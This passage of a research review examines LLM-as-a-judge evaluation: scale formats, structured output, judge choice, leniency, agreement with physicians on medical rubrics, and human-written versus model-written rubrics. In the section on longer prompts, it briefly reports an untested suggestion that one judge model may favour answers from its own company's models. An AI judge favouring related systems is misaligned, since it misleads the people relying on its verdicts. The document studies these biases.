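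| Change | GPT-4o, scores altered | GPT-4o, correlation with people | Qwen3-8B, scores altered | Qwen3-8B, correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.567 | – | 0.509 |
| Levels listed from 5 to 1 | 23.6% | 0.584 | 46.2% | 0.522 |
| Levels in random order | 22.6% | 0.595 | 34.9% | 0.483 |
| Letters E to A | 18.2% | 0.563 | 30.5% | 0.484 |
| Roman numerals | 16.5% | 0.575 | 33.0% | 0.481 |

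The correlations never moved by more than about 0.03, even when nearly half the scores changed. Someone who validates a judge by its correlation with human ratings could easily miss this instability.

The paper recommends unconventional formats such as descending lists or letter grades, and warns against random order. The table only weakly supports this, because letter grades slightly lowered both judges' correlations and random order gave GPT-4o its highest correlation. The warning is about using a single scrambled list, so it doesn't contradict the advice to average over several.

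Li, Dou and colleagues also varied the score attached to the reference answer. When the prompt included a reference with a score from 1 to 4, DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen judges tended to give the graded work a similar score. A reference with full marks didn't cause this distortion, and it gave the best or nearly the best agreement with people. This test is less controlled than the others because each score came with a different reference answer, so the judges may have been reacting to the text as well as the score.

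### What the numbers on a scale mean

Changing the scale is also an imperfect test, because a finer scale lets the judge express more. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six LLM judges score the same 150 items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. They allowed fractions on all three scales, which reduced this problem. They compared the two groups' average scores using the intraclass correlation, which reaches 1 only if the scores themselves match, not just the rankings.

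| Scale | Agreement between judges and people, all tasks | Sentence similarity | Chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.905 | 0.517 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.878 | 0.570 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.928 | 0.470 |

Agreement was highest overall on the 0–5 scale, but not on every task, and each task had only 25 items. People may also use the three scales differently, so the lower agreement on 0–10 is not necessarily caused by the judges.

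The researchers then converted all the scores to the same range and compared the ones each judge gave on the three scales. Average agreement was 0.949 for toxicity but only 0.740 for chatbot answers. The scale seems to affect a judge's scores more when the quality being graded is less clearly defined.

A scale from 0 to 100 also offers fewer real choices than it appears to. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, had three judges score 15,406 chatbot answers in several formats, and found that between 75 and 99.6 percent of the scores out of 100 were multiples of five. They estimate how many levels a judge is really using from how often its scores coincide:

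effective levels = 1 ÷ probability that two randomly chosen answers get the same score

A judge that passes half the answers and fails the other half has a probability of 0.5, so it uses two levels. By this measure, the scale from 0 to 100 was equivalent to 7 to 10 levels and the scale from 1 to 5 to 3 to 4 levels.

A scale with too few levels makes it hard to pick the best answer, because many answers tie and the choice between them is left to luck. With about four answers to each prompt, a single pass-or-fail verdict left a tie for first place on 77 to 78 percent of prompts, compared with 40 to 47 percent for scores out of 100. DeepSeek V4 Flash's top choice matched GPT-4's 50.5 percent of the time with pass or fail, 58.2 percent with a 1 to 5 scale and 60.7 percent with a 0 to 100 scale. Choosing at random would have matched 35.7 percent of the time. However, these rates only show agreement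 with another model's scores, and when the researchers trained models on the selected answers, they couldn't detect a difference between the formats.

Some statistics can be high despite these ties. Suppose the right order of three answers is A, B, C, and the judge passes A and B but fails C. Kendall's tau-b, a rank correlation that adjusts for ties, is 0.82, even though the judge's verdicts don't show whether A or B is better. By tau-b, pass or fail was the best format for two of the three judges.

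A rubric with several yes-or-no criteria produces fewer ties because the verdicts are added together. The Moon rubric's five verdicts can produce ten different scores, from 0 to 9 points after clipping. Comparing answers in pairs avoids a scale, but the order of the answers can again affect the verdict. DeepSeek and Qwen tended to prefer whichever answer came second, and Nemotron, the third judge, tended to prefer the first. Shown the same answer twice, Nemotron declared a tie only 42 percent of the time.

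The numbers on a scale can also suggest a meaning that its author didn't intend. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten recent models rate the sentiment of 501 short texts and the toxicity of 521 others. They tested each model with every combination of four scales (1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100) and three prompt lengths, for a total of 120 designs per task. Between 10 and 15 people had rated each text from 1 to 7.

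After conversion to the same scale, a design's average score typically differed from people's by only 0.11 points. Errors on individual texts were larger, averaging 0.37 points for sentiment and 0.61 for toxicity, because scores that are too high and too low cancel out in a design's average. Two widely used toxicity classifiers did worse, with average errors of 0.97 and 1.31.

Changing only the scale shifted a judge's average toxicity score by up to 0.93 points. Without the scale from −3 to 3, the largest shift was 0.29. Adding 4 converts a score on that scale to the 1-to-7 scale, so a harmless sentence should get −3, which becomes 1. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that the shift occurs when a judge takes 0 to mean "not toxic" and gives the sentence 0, which becomes 4. Two of their results fit this explanation. Prompts that described every level reduced the problem, and scores for sentiment,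 which has a neutral midpoint, never shifted by more than 0.24.

### Answering in a fixed format

Software has to extract the verdict from the judge's response. When Ayyagari let Gemini 2.5 Pro answer in free text, the software failed to extract about 24 percent of the model's verdicts. He then made the judges fill in a fixed structure for the main experiment. For this, many systems use JSON, a text format with a labelled field for each piece of information.

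Asking for JSON in the prompt doesn't guarantee it. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) found that models with at least 1.5 billion parameters reliably included the requested JSON somewhere in their output, but few consistently returned nothing else. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model, sometimes left out the closing brackets. A setting that is supposed to enforce the format can also fail without warning. In a controlled test by *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), one setting produced 0 correctly structured outputs out of 20 and another produced 20, yet checks that looked only for a score passed both.

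It is less clear whether the format affects the judgment itself. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a test of judges that grade how AI agents use software tools, compared a free-form prompt with one that asked for a JSON entry on each quality. With one pairing of judge and agent, the JSON prompt raised agreement with the correct verdicts by 4.8 to 6.5 percentage points. With another, agreement rose by 3.9 points on easy tasks and 2.4 on medium ones but fell by 0.8 on hard ones. The JSON prompt also made the judge consider each quality separately, so the gains may not come from the format.

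A judge that follows instructions well can give its rating in plain language. In *Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation* (2025), Qwen models asked to write "The rating is ..." did so more than 99.7 percent of the time. Users can find out whether a judge needs a forced format by counting the outputs that their software fails to parse.

### Changing the judge

In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's experiment, the choice of model mattered most overall. Each model tended to score too high or too low on both tasks. Across the 12 combinations of scale and prompt, five different models had the highest agreement with people on sentiment, and six did on toxicity. GLM-5.3 came first in four of the toxicity combinations and ninth in two others. A comparison of judges that uses only one prompt and one scale can therefore rank a model first that would not come first with another prompt.

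Averaging the scores from three judge designs with different models brought the average score 35 to 37 percent closer to people's, because some of the models' biases cancelled out. Adding more judges helped little.

A judge's rankings can be consistent across runs and still differ from another judge's. Ayyagari listed 15 expected results, such as a newer model beating an older one. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge, 12 of them held in all ten runs, but only 8 held with every judge used to test them. Repeating the grading with Gemini alone would not have shown that the other four depended on the choice of judge.

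The effect of a prompt can also reverse from one judge to another. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) tried nine kinds of prompt with four open judges on texts in 27 languages. The judge explained 8.7 percent of the variation in scores, and the kind of prompt explained 1.2 percent. Particular combinations of judge and prompt explained another 5.6 percent, because the same prompt raised some judges' scores and lowered others'.

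Translating the instructions into the language of the text raised the average score Gemma 3 gave by 0.83 points out of 5 and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32, with a drop of 2.16 on Yoruba. Most of the texts were human-written references, so a drop that large probably means Aya was marking down good work. Gemma's scores had been unusually low with the basic English prompt, which explains part of its rise. On machine translations into African languages, the translated instructions gave Gemma its best correlation with human scores (0.455) and Aya its worst (0.219). Native speakers had checked only some of the translated prompts, so bad translations may have caused part of the effect.

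The judge's scores varied least between languages when the prompt had it reason step by step, but they correlated best with human scores when the prompt gave it a role suited to the task and language. The human scores covered only translations and English summaries.

### Longer prompts and stricter verdicts

Vaugrante and Hagendorff also had the ten models check answers to 600 very hard exam questions. Each model saw the question, Gemini 3.1 Pro's answer and the correct answer, and judged whether Gemini's answer was right. Combining the ten models with three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort gave 60 designs. Their average accuracy was 96.5 percent, and reducing the reasoning effort made almost no difference.

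That accuracy partly reflects how the researchers determined the correct verdicts. For 553 of the 600 answers, at least 90 percent of the designs agreed, and the researchers took the majority verdict as the truth, so an error that nearly all the judges shared would count as correct. The researchers settled the other 47 by hand, and the judges were only 64.4 percent accurate on those.

Judges with similar accuracy made very different kinds of error. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors that are false passes, meaning wrong answers that it accepted:

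leniency = false passes ÷ (false passes + false rejections)

With the shortest prompt, leniency was 81.3 percent. With the longest, it fell to 52.4 percent, while accuracy fell slightly, from 96.6 to 96.0 percent. The error counts show that most of the change came from judges rejecting more correct answers:

| Judge | False passes, short prompt | False passes, long prompt | False rejections, short prompt | False rejections, long prompt |
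|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 330 | 249 | 76 | 226 |
| GPT-5.5 | 31 | 18 | 7 | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 22 | 22 | 9 | 56 |
| gpt-oss 120b | 16 | 4 | 9 | 25 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 74 | 61 | 2 | 2 |

GPT-5.6 Terra's leniency dropped from 71 to 28 percent although it accepted exactly as many wrong answers as before. A judge can lower its leniency figure just by rejecting good work, so the number of false passes is more useful to anyone worried about them. Gemini 3.7 Flash stayed lenient with every prompt. The researchers suggest that it may favour answers from models made by the same company, as the one it graded was, but they didn't test this.

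The long prompt also gave different instructions, telling the judge to check that the reasoning behind an answer was sound and to reject the whole answer for one critical error, even if the final result looked plausible. A judge that rejected a correct result because of faulty reasoning was following its instructions, but the study could count this as a false rejection. Some of the added strictness may therefore come from the stricter instructions rather than the prompt's length.

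### When a short prompt is enough

Vaugrante and Hagendorff advise researchers to prefer minimal prompts. This is compatible with the finding that removing the criteria makes scores less valid, because their shortest prompts still contained a criterion. The sentiment prompt named the quality and defined 1 as very negative, 4 as neutral and 7 as very positive. Language models already interpret those words well, so further detail left the model's agreement with people (Krippendorff's alpha) at about 0.96. In the exam task, the correct answer served as the criterion.

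Toxicity is harder to define than sentiment, and human raters agreed with one another less about it. For toxicity, the longest prompt raised the judges' agreement with people from 0.910 to 0.941, though much of that gain came from clearing up the confusion over the −3 to 3 scale.

The Moon rubric needs more words because it contains decisions that no model could guess. A judge asked only whether the shadow answer is good would probably mark the shadow as an error, since it was trained on some astronomy. But it could not infer that the rubric deducts 4 points for this error and 1 for going over 120 words.

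Longer wording that adds no such decisions may make judges agree more with one another without making them agree more with people. *Agreement Without Alignment* clarified existing rubrics without using any human grades. On news summaries, kappa among three Claude judges rose from 0.707 to 0.757, but their agreement with people did not improve.

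## Comparisons of judges with expert graders

Researchers usually check a judge by having it and a group of experts grade the same work by the same criteria, then comparing their verdicts. Because experts also disagree with one another, researchers usually compare the judge's agreement with the experts to the experts' agreement among themselves. The result therefore depends on the experts as well as the judge.

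Many such comparisons are in medicine, and several build on HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots that OpenAI released in 2025. Physicians wrote criteria for its 5,000 realistic health conversations, and each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. For example, a response might earn 7 points for saying that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, or lose 8 for advising a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. Researchers have since reused both the criteria and the judge, GPT-4.1.

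### The audit of Google's AI Overviews

In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) evaluated AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that Google shows above its search results. In September 2026 they sent Google 3,611 HealthBench questions and got an overview for 96.4 percent of them. GPT-4.1 then graded 3,474 overviews on 41,180 criteria in total, with a separate call for each criterion.

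The researchers also re-tested the judge, GPT-4.1, on 3,000 randomly drawn rows of HealthBench's physician-graded chatbot answers, with 6,200 physician verdicts. Its macro-F1 (which gives "met" and "not met" equal weight) was 0.707, compared with 0.681 between physicians. This closely reproduced the 0.709 that OpenAI had reported for the judge.

The re-test covers only 34 criteria that many conversations share, though, while 85 percent of the criteria in the audit each apply to only one conversation. Overviews met 91 percent of the shared criteria for accuracy and completeness, but 43 percent of the single-conversation ones. The judge's error rates may well differ between the two kinds too.

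Overviews earned 38.2 percent of the available points. They scored higher on accuracy (54.2 percent) than on completeness (21.6 percent), and omissions accounted for most of the points lost even on accuracy. Length may explain some of this, because HealthBench's criteria were written for somewhat longer answers. In emergencies, 94.9 percent of overviews included advice to seek care with the right urgency.

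For 2,065 of the overviews, the physicians' criteria included a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2 percent of those overviews contained at least one such claim. The judge passed 93.4 percent of overviews on a more general shared criterion, that the answer be free of factual errors, yet 28 percent of those that passed also contained one of the specific claims. Some of these claims may be bad advice rather than false statements, but the judge probably also finds an error more easily when the rubric specifies it.

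The 22.2 percent figure is sensitive to false alarms, because one wrong verdict is enough to flag an overview. If a rubric names four harmful claims and the judge wrongly finds each of them 3 percent of the time, it will flag about 11 percent of harmless overviews. The re-test doesn't show how often this happens.

Agnoli and colleagues used a second model to check whether the pages an overview cited supported its statements, and it classified 47.1 percent of them as supported. They then compared that model with people on 100 statements and used the Rogan–Gladen formula to correct for its errors, which raised the estimate to 56.7 percent, with an interval of 45.3 to 68.6. They did not correct the rubric scores in this way. Overviews with better-supported statements were no more accurate or complete by the physicians' criteria.

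### How closely physicians agree

*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) also uses GPT-4.1 as the judge, on cases built from online medical forums. It compared the judge with two physicians on 50 cases and 292 criteria. The judge's macro-F1 was 0.76, higher than in the HealthBench re-test, but the physicians reached 0.89 with each other. GPT-4.1 therefore looks slightly better than physicians in the HealthBench re-test and clearly worse in *LiveMedBench*, mainly because the physicians in *LiveMedBench* agreed more with each other. The two studies also used different cases and criteria.

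Yan and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 give each answer a single overall score without the rubric. Those scores had a correlation of 0.26 with the physicians' scores, compared with 0.54 for the rubric-based scores. If the physicians used the same rubric, as the set-up suggests, this comparison favours the rubric-based judge.

*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japan's health system. Two physicians graded an answer to each conversation and agreed on 75.6 percent of the verdicts, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.51. A group that included physician co-authors settled the disagreements, and the resulting verdicts became the reference for testing nine judge set-ups. All nine had a higher F1 with the reference than the two physicians had with each other (0.756), and Qwen3.8-27B had the highest, at 0.851.

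This doesn't mean that the judges grade better than physicians, because a settled reference, such as the median of several experts, is easier to match than another individual. If the reference kept the 75.6 percent of verdicts on which the two physicians agreed and used one physician's verdict for each of the rest, the physicians matched it on about 88 percent of verdicts on average (75.6 + 24.4 ÷ 2). That figure is biased in the physicians' favor because they helped to make the reference.

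Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*. Three senior physicians, who had not helped to write the rubrics, graded 159 interpretations of laboratory reports without seeing one another's verdicts or the judge's. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, had a macro-F1 of 0.930 against the physicians' majority verdict over 1,296 verdicts. When each physician was compared with the other two, with a fourth physician deciding where those two disagreed, the physicians' average macro-F1 was 0.904. All the interpretations came from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the result may not hold for other models' answers.

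The largest comparison is in *ClinConsensus*, the Chinese test for which Zheng and colleagues chose GPT-5.1 as the main judge because of its strictness. Two groups of physicians, 135 people in all, graded the same answers from eleven models, giving 82,500 pairs of verdicts. Macro-F1 between the two groups ranged from 0.706 to 0.837, depending on which model wrote the answers. The low values came largely from plausible answers that only implied details such as emergency thresholds or follow-up plans.

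| Study | Judge | Judge with physicians | Physicians with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agnoli and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 0.707 | 0.681 |
| Yan and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Zheng and colleagues | GPT-5.1 | 0.759 | 0.772 |
| Hisada and colleagues | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.851, with settled verdicts | 0.756 |
| Zhao and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b | 0.930, with a majority of three | 0.904, each with the other two |

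GPT-5.1 comes close to the physicians in this table, but it marked only 36.9 percent of the criteria as met, while the two groups of physicians marked 51.0 and 54.3 percent. With 30 criteria per case, that is about 11 met criteria per answer instead of 15 or 16. *ClinConsensus* gives an answer no credit unless it meets at least 10, a threshold chosen because physicians' own answers met about 10 on average. But other physicians graded those answers, so the models' answers, which GPT-5.1 grades, are held to a stricter standard. Training a small judge, Qwen3-8B, on physicians' verdicts raised its average macro-F1 from 0.777 to 0.826 on answers from models not seen in training.

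### Chemistry answers and research code

Outside medicine, Rao and Callison-Burch's chemistry test compares Gemini 3 Flash with teaching assistants. Even with five graded examples, Gemini was less accurate (80.7 percent) than the older classifier (86.8 percent), which had trained on other students' answers to the same four questions. But when the classifier's developers trained it on three of the questions and tested it on the fourth, its accuracy was only between 60.6 and 68.7 percent. A course that sets the same exam every year might do better with the classifier if someone has already graded about a thousand answers, whereas the language-model judge needs only the rubric to start.

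Accuracy also varied between questions. When given examples, the judge had a kappa of 0.83 on a question that asked students to find the mistakes in a flawed answer, and 0.44 on one about why removing each successive electron from silicon takes more energy. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the first task made it clearer whether a student had met each criterion.

Starace and colleagues tested PaperBench's judge on five partial replications of machine-learning papers. They graded these by hand against the rubric trees and treated their own grades as correct. With o3-mini as the judge, the F1 score was 0.83. We can't tell whether this is as good as an expert without also knowing how closely two people agree when they grade the same code.

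### Research reports and chatbot answers

Some studies have no expert verdicts and compare judges with each other. Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash grade reports by three research agents on 65 questions about AI, using 931 criteria written by experienced AI researchers. The two judges gave the same verdict 78.5 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.53. The table shows the share of available points each agent earned from these judges and from the benchmark's original judge, Claude Sonnet 3.5.

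| Agent | Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | Sonnet 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini DeepResearch | 0.692 | 0.810 | 0.693 |
| OpenAI DeepResearch | 0.620 | 0.771 | 0.703 |
| Grok3 DeepSearch | 0.579 | 0.618 | 0.441 |

Both newer judges ranked Google's agent first, but its lead was statistically significant only with Sonnet 4.5 as judge. The original judge put OpenAI's agent slightly ahead. On individual questions, the two newer judges ranked all three agents in the same order only 23 percent of the time, compared with the 17 percent expected from random rankings without ties.

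In three quarters of the disagreements between Gemini and Sonnet, Gemini passed a criterion that Sonnet failed. Without expert verdicts, we can't tell whether Gemini was too lenient or Sonnet too strict. Gemini's higher pass rate doesn't look like bias towards Google, since it raised the score of OpenAI's agent even more.

The third Autorubric test uses 100 chatbot conversations. The labels are synthetic, so agreement with them isn't agreement with experts, but they do show where Gemini 3 Flash erred most:

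| Criterion | Exact match | Within one level |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy (met or not met) | 87.0% | – |
| Length (too brief, too verbose or just right) | 81.0% | – |
| Naturalness (four levels) | 58.0% | 93.0% |
| Satisfaction (four levels) | 42.0% | 85.0% |
| Specificity (four levels) | 39.5% | 86.4% |
| Helpfulness (four levels) | 38.0% | 85.0% |

An exact match is harder with four levels than with two, so the table doesn't prove that yes-or-no criteria are better. But the judge's errors were mostly ratings that were too high. It rated 61 answers "very satisfied", compared with 19 in the labels, and it rated every answer labelled "moderately specific" as "very specific".

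The judge was similarly lenient on the two criteria where it scored highest. It accepted 11 of the 28 answers that contained factual errors and recognised only 2 of the 14 that were too long. It would have scored 66 percent on length by calling every answer "just right".

### Which criteria judges grade well

Judges agree best with expert graders on criteria that require something definite. In the chemistry test, Gemini matched the teaching assistants on 31 of 32 answers about whether the fifth electron feels a stronger pull from the nucleus. Agreement was much lower when Gemini had to decide whether an explanation went far enough. On whether the student had explained that whole-number ratios mean matter comes in indivisible units, it matched on 17 of 29 answers, with a kappa close to zero. Agreement was lowest on the criterion for a partial explanation that Gemini had often credited when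 the human grader had not.

The physicians in Zhao and colleagues' study found some of the same things difficult. These are the macro-F1 scores by kind of criterion:

| What the criterion asks about | Judge | Average physician |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating a clinical index or score | 0.968 | 0.962 |
| Identifying the relevant findings | 0.912 | 0.873 |
| Serious errors that the answer must not contain | 0.906 | 0.930 |
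| Naming the rule that applies and its source | 0.902 | 0.871 |
| Recommending the next step | 0.873 | 0.809 |
| Applying the rule to this patient | 0.848 | 0.801 |

Physicians agreed least when grading how an answer applied a guideline to a patient, which takes more judgment than checking a calculation. The judge did worse than the physicians only on serious errors. The gap is small and could be due to chance, but these verdicts matter most because the benchmark gives an answer no points if the judge finds even one serious error.

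In the research reports, the two judges disagreed on 27.9 percent of the criteria that called for critical analysis, such as weighing a method's strengths and limitations, compared with 21.5 percent of criteria overall. They disagreed least, about 14 percent of the time, on criteria that asked for a list or for depth. These comparisons are rough because Rao and Callison-Burch sorted the criteria by keyword, and only a few fell into those last two groups.

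High agreement on an easy criterion may also mean little. The judge matched the teaching assistants on 27 of 29 answers about whether elements combine to form compounds, but kappa was zero, because nearly every student had met the criterion.

### Errors that judges and experts share

Even perfect agreement with experts doesn't make a judge's verdicts correct. If two teachers both believed that the Earth's shadow causes the Moon's phases, a judge with the same misconception would give the same grades.

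A judge can also share mistakes with the systems it grades, and Zhao and colleagues warn that agreement with physicians doesn't rule this out. Their set-up has a related weakness, because gpt-oss-120b was both the judge and the model that helped physicians check the criteria against medical sources. The physicians had the final say, but a misreading they missed could have entered the rubric and led the same model to pass answers that repeated it.

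Comparisons of this kind can also overlook mistakes that the rubric doesn't mention. Hisada and colleagues point out that such comparisons test only whether the judge applies the given criteria faithfully. If an answer invents a drug interaction and no criterion covers it, the judge and the physicians can agree on every verdict and still miss the mistake.

### Vague and faulty criteria

If a criterion is so vague that physicians can't agree on what it requires, a judge can match their level of agreement without grading well. Rewriting the criterion might increase the physicians' agreement with each other more than the judge's agreement with them. Zhao and colleagues therefore don't treat their judge's higher figures on naming and applying evidence as a sign that it grades better than physicians.

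A criterion can also be clear but wrong. Hisada and colleagues found HealthBench criteria that deducted 8 points for correct first aid. In one conversation, they found one criterion that awarded 7 points for stopping a medication and another that deducted 10 points for stopping it. A judge and a physician who both follow such criteria can agree fully and still grade a response incorrectly.

Other criteria were right only in some countries. One conversation, originally in Brazilian Portuguese, was about sudden chest pain, and its rubric gave 9 points for telling the user to call a Brazilian emergency number. The researchers had 18 models answer in Japanese, three times each. None of the 54 answers met the translated criterion, but 48 met it once the number was changed to Japan's 119. One answer by Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.51 on the translated rubric and 0.84 on the adapted one.

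The clinical reasoning benchmark has a milder version of this problem. An answer had to name a supporting source, usually a Chinese guideline, to earn the points for matching evidence, but the prompts asked only for an interpretation of the case. The ten models averaged 0.165 on these criteria and 0.366 on applying the evidence. The judge agreed well with physicians that the sources were missing, but this agreement doesn't establish whether an answer should lose points for omitting them.

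### Totals that are right by cancellation

A judge can reach the correct total even when its verdicts on individual criteria are wrong. The shadow answer about the Moon earned 4 points for stating that sunlight always lights half the Moon and lost 4 for attributing the phases to the Earth's shadow. A judge that overlooked both statements would still give it the correct total of 2 points, but the writer wouldn't learn about the mistake from its feedback.

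In the Japanese study, GPT-6.1-Sol agreed with the reference verdicts better than the two physicians agreed with each other (an F1 of 0.795 against 0.756). But its scores for whole answers were further off, by 0.261 on average, compared with 0.235 between the physicians. One likely explanation is that its mistakes tended to go in the same direction, so they added up instead of canceling out.

Model rankings can stay much the same even when a change of rubric alters many individual verdicts. Hisada and colleagues graded the same answers with the translated and the adapted rubrics, using the 44 conversations that themselves needed no changes. Where the wording of a criterion had changed, 17.7 percent of the verdicts flipped, compared with 7.3 percent where it had not. But the average score on these conversations rose by only 0.018, partly because some of the changes offset one another. Over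 all 79 conversations, the two versions ranked the 18 models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.817. The leaderboard therefore gave little sign that the translated rubric checked for Brazilian phone numbers.

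## Experiments that compare human-written and model-written rubrics

Physicians wrote the HealthBench criteria, some of which were faulty. Hiring physicians for every new question is slow and expensive, so many developers have a language model write the criteria instead. How well this works depends on what the model is given before it writes. On pairs of answers chosen to be hard to judge, judges do far worse with model-written criteria than with human-written ones.

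### General, expert and instant rubrics

A fixed general rubric applies the same criteria to every piece of work, such as accuracy, completeness and clarity. Its writers can test it once and reuse it, and scores on different tasks refer to the same qualities. But it leaves out criteria specific to a particular task. A general rubric for explanations wouldn't include a criterion about the Earth's shadow, so the judge would have to spot a mistake about it without the rubric's help.

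Experts can write criteria for a single task, as in the Moon rubric, but this takes time (several weeks per paper for PaperBench). A model can write a rubric within seconds, even for a task nobody anticipated, but then no one checks the criteria before they affect a score.

*RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) compared general and specific human criteria on HealthBench. It tested whether several Qwen models preferred a physician's answer to a bad one when given no rubric, 5 general criteria, 37 criteria shared by many conversations, or the criteria that physicians had written for that conversation. The judges were most accurate with the specific criteria. With general criteria, they often scored both answers the same because the bad answer met those criteria too. But a model had written the bad answers to satisfy criteria from other, randomly chosen conversations. Such answers are probably easy to detect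 with specific criteria, so the advantage of specific criteria may be smaller with ordinary bad answers.

### How a model writes criteria

The simplest way to have a model write a rubric is to show it the task and ask what a good answer needs. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared this with methods that give the model more information. GPT-4o wrote the criteria and used them to pick the better of two answers. The table shows how often it picked correctly on JudgeBench, a set of hard questions about knowledge, reasoning, maths and code, and how often it matched people's preferences between chatbot answers.

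| What the judge used | JudgeBench | Chatbot preferences |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Criteria written from the task alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| Criteria written from the task and eight sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% |
| The same, after repeated revision | 73.3% | 73.7% |

Rubrics that the model wrote from the task alone worked worse than no rubric. Giving the model sample answers helped on JudgeBench because they show how real answers differ, but on chatbot preferences only the revised rubrics worked better than no rubric.

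During revision, the model splits a criterion into narrower ones if more than two of the eight sample answers meet it. It also drops criteria that overlap with others, and criteria that favour answers from a weak model, Llama 3 8B, over those from GPT-4o. It stops once it has rejected 15 proposals. On JudgeBench, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20. The scoring formula then gives less weight to correlated criteria.

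Dropping criteria that favour the weak model assumes that the strong model's answers are better in every respect. If GPT-4o tended to write Moon explanations of 150 words and Llama kept to 100, this rule could remove the word-limit criterion, even though the task states the limit.

Another method shows the model two answers, one of which people preferred, and asks how they differ. This needs preference data, but it steers the model away from criteria that every answer meets. Dhole's RubricRAG instead finds similar questions that already have expert rubrics and shows the model up to 20 of them. The resulting criteria were closer to the experts' criteria than ones written from the task alone. RubricRAG only works where experts have already written many rubrics, and two similar questions may still need different criteria.

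A model can also write several versions of a criterion and keep the one that works best on sample answers. *From Structure to Validity* chose versions that separated the sample answers well and on which two judges agreed. Of the criteria chosen this way, 17.84 percent were invalid, some because they had little to do with the task. For example, a criterion might reward stating that the Moon's cycle takes 29.5 days because good explanations mention this more often than bad ones, even though the child doesn't need that figure. Removing invalid versions before the selection solved this problem, but accuracy on 750 difficult pairs rose only from 49.0 to 49.9 percent.

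### The same judge with three rubrics

Those difficult pairs came from *RubricBench*, a test that Zhang, Zhou and colleagues released in March 2026. It measures how much a judge's accuracy depends on who wrote the rubric. The researchers took pairs of answers, with people's preferences between them, from three existing collections. They kept a pair if it met at least one of three conditions: the task combined several requirements, the worse answer looked better, or errors in the reasoning meant that the final answer alone couldn't settle which was better. An answer counted as looking better if it was at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted or more confident in tone. This left 1,147 pairs, mostly about general chat, code, science and maths.

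For each task, two annotators separately wrote yes-or-no criteria, and a senior reviewer kept the ones they agreed on. Most rubrics have four to six criteria. The annotators saw the task but neither of the two answers, so they couldn't tailor the criteria to the answer they liked. Afterwards the team tried some of the rubrics on other answers.

Each judge then chose between the two answers with no rubric, with a rubric it had written from the task, and with the human one:

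| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Without a rubric, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek scored below the 50 percent expected from guessing, which is possible because the researchers deliberately chose misleading pairs. Each judge scored 22 to 28 points higher with human rubrics than with rubrics it wrote itself, and the gap was about as large for the strongest judges as for the weakest.

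More computation didn't help. When GPT-4o-mini wrote 32 rubrics instead of 4, its accuracy fell from 48.0 to 46.8 percent. Two rounds of revision left Gemini 3 Flash almost unchanged at 58.2 percent. With two randomly chosen human-written criteria, it reached 75.4 percent.

The researchers also asked two people to judge 100 of the pairs. These judges were right 92 percent of the time with the human-written rubrics and 61 percent with rubrics written by Gemini. Gemini was right on 83 percent of the same pairs with the human-written rubrics and 54 percent with its own, so people did not do much better than the model when the rubrics were bad.

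### What the models' criteria leave out

Zhang and colleagues compared the criteria from five rubric-writing methods with the human-written ones. A generated criterion counted as a match only if it would pass and fail essentially the same answers as a human-written criterion.

| Method | Criteria per task | Human criteria it recovered | Its criteria that matched no human one |
|---|---|---|---|
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% |
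| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% |
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% |
| OpenRubric | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% |

CheckEval recovered the most, possibly because it starts from broad criteria that people chose.

The figures in the last column, which the paper calls hallucination rates, overstate how much of the output is irrelevant, because the human rubrics are deliberately short. If a model writes 15 criteria and the human rubric has 5, then 10 of the 15 will go unmatched even when the model recovers all 5, unless several of its criteria match the same human one. In another analysis, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how necessary each criterion was to the task. It put 17.9 percent of the models' criteria in the lowest category (irrelevant or invented), compared with 10.1 percent of the human ones, which is a real difference but much smaller than one would expect from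 the hallucination rates.

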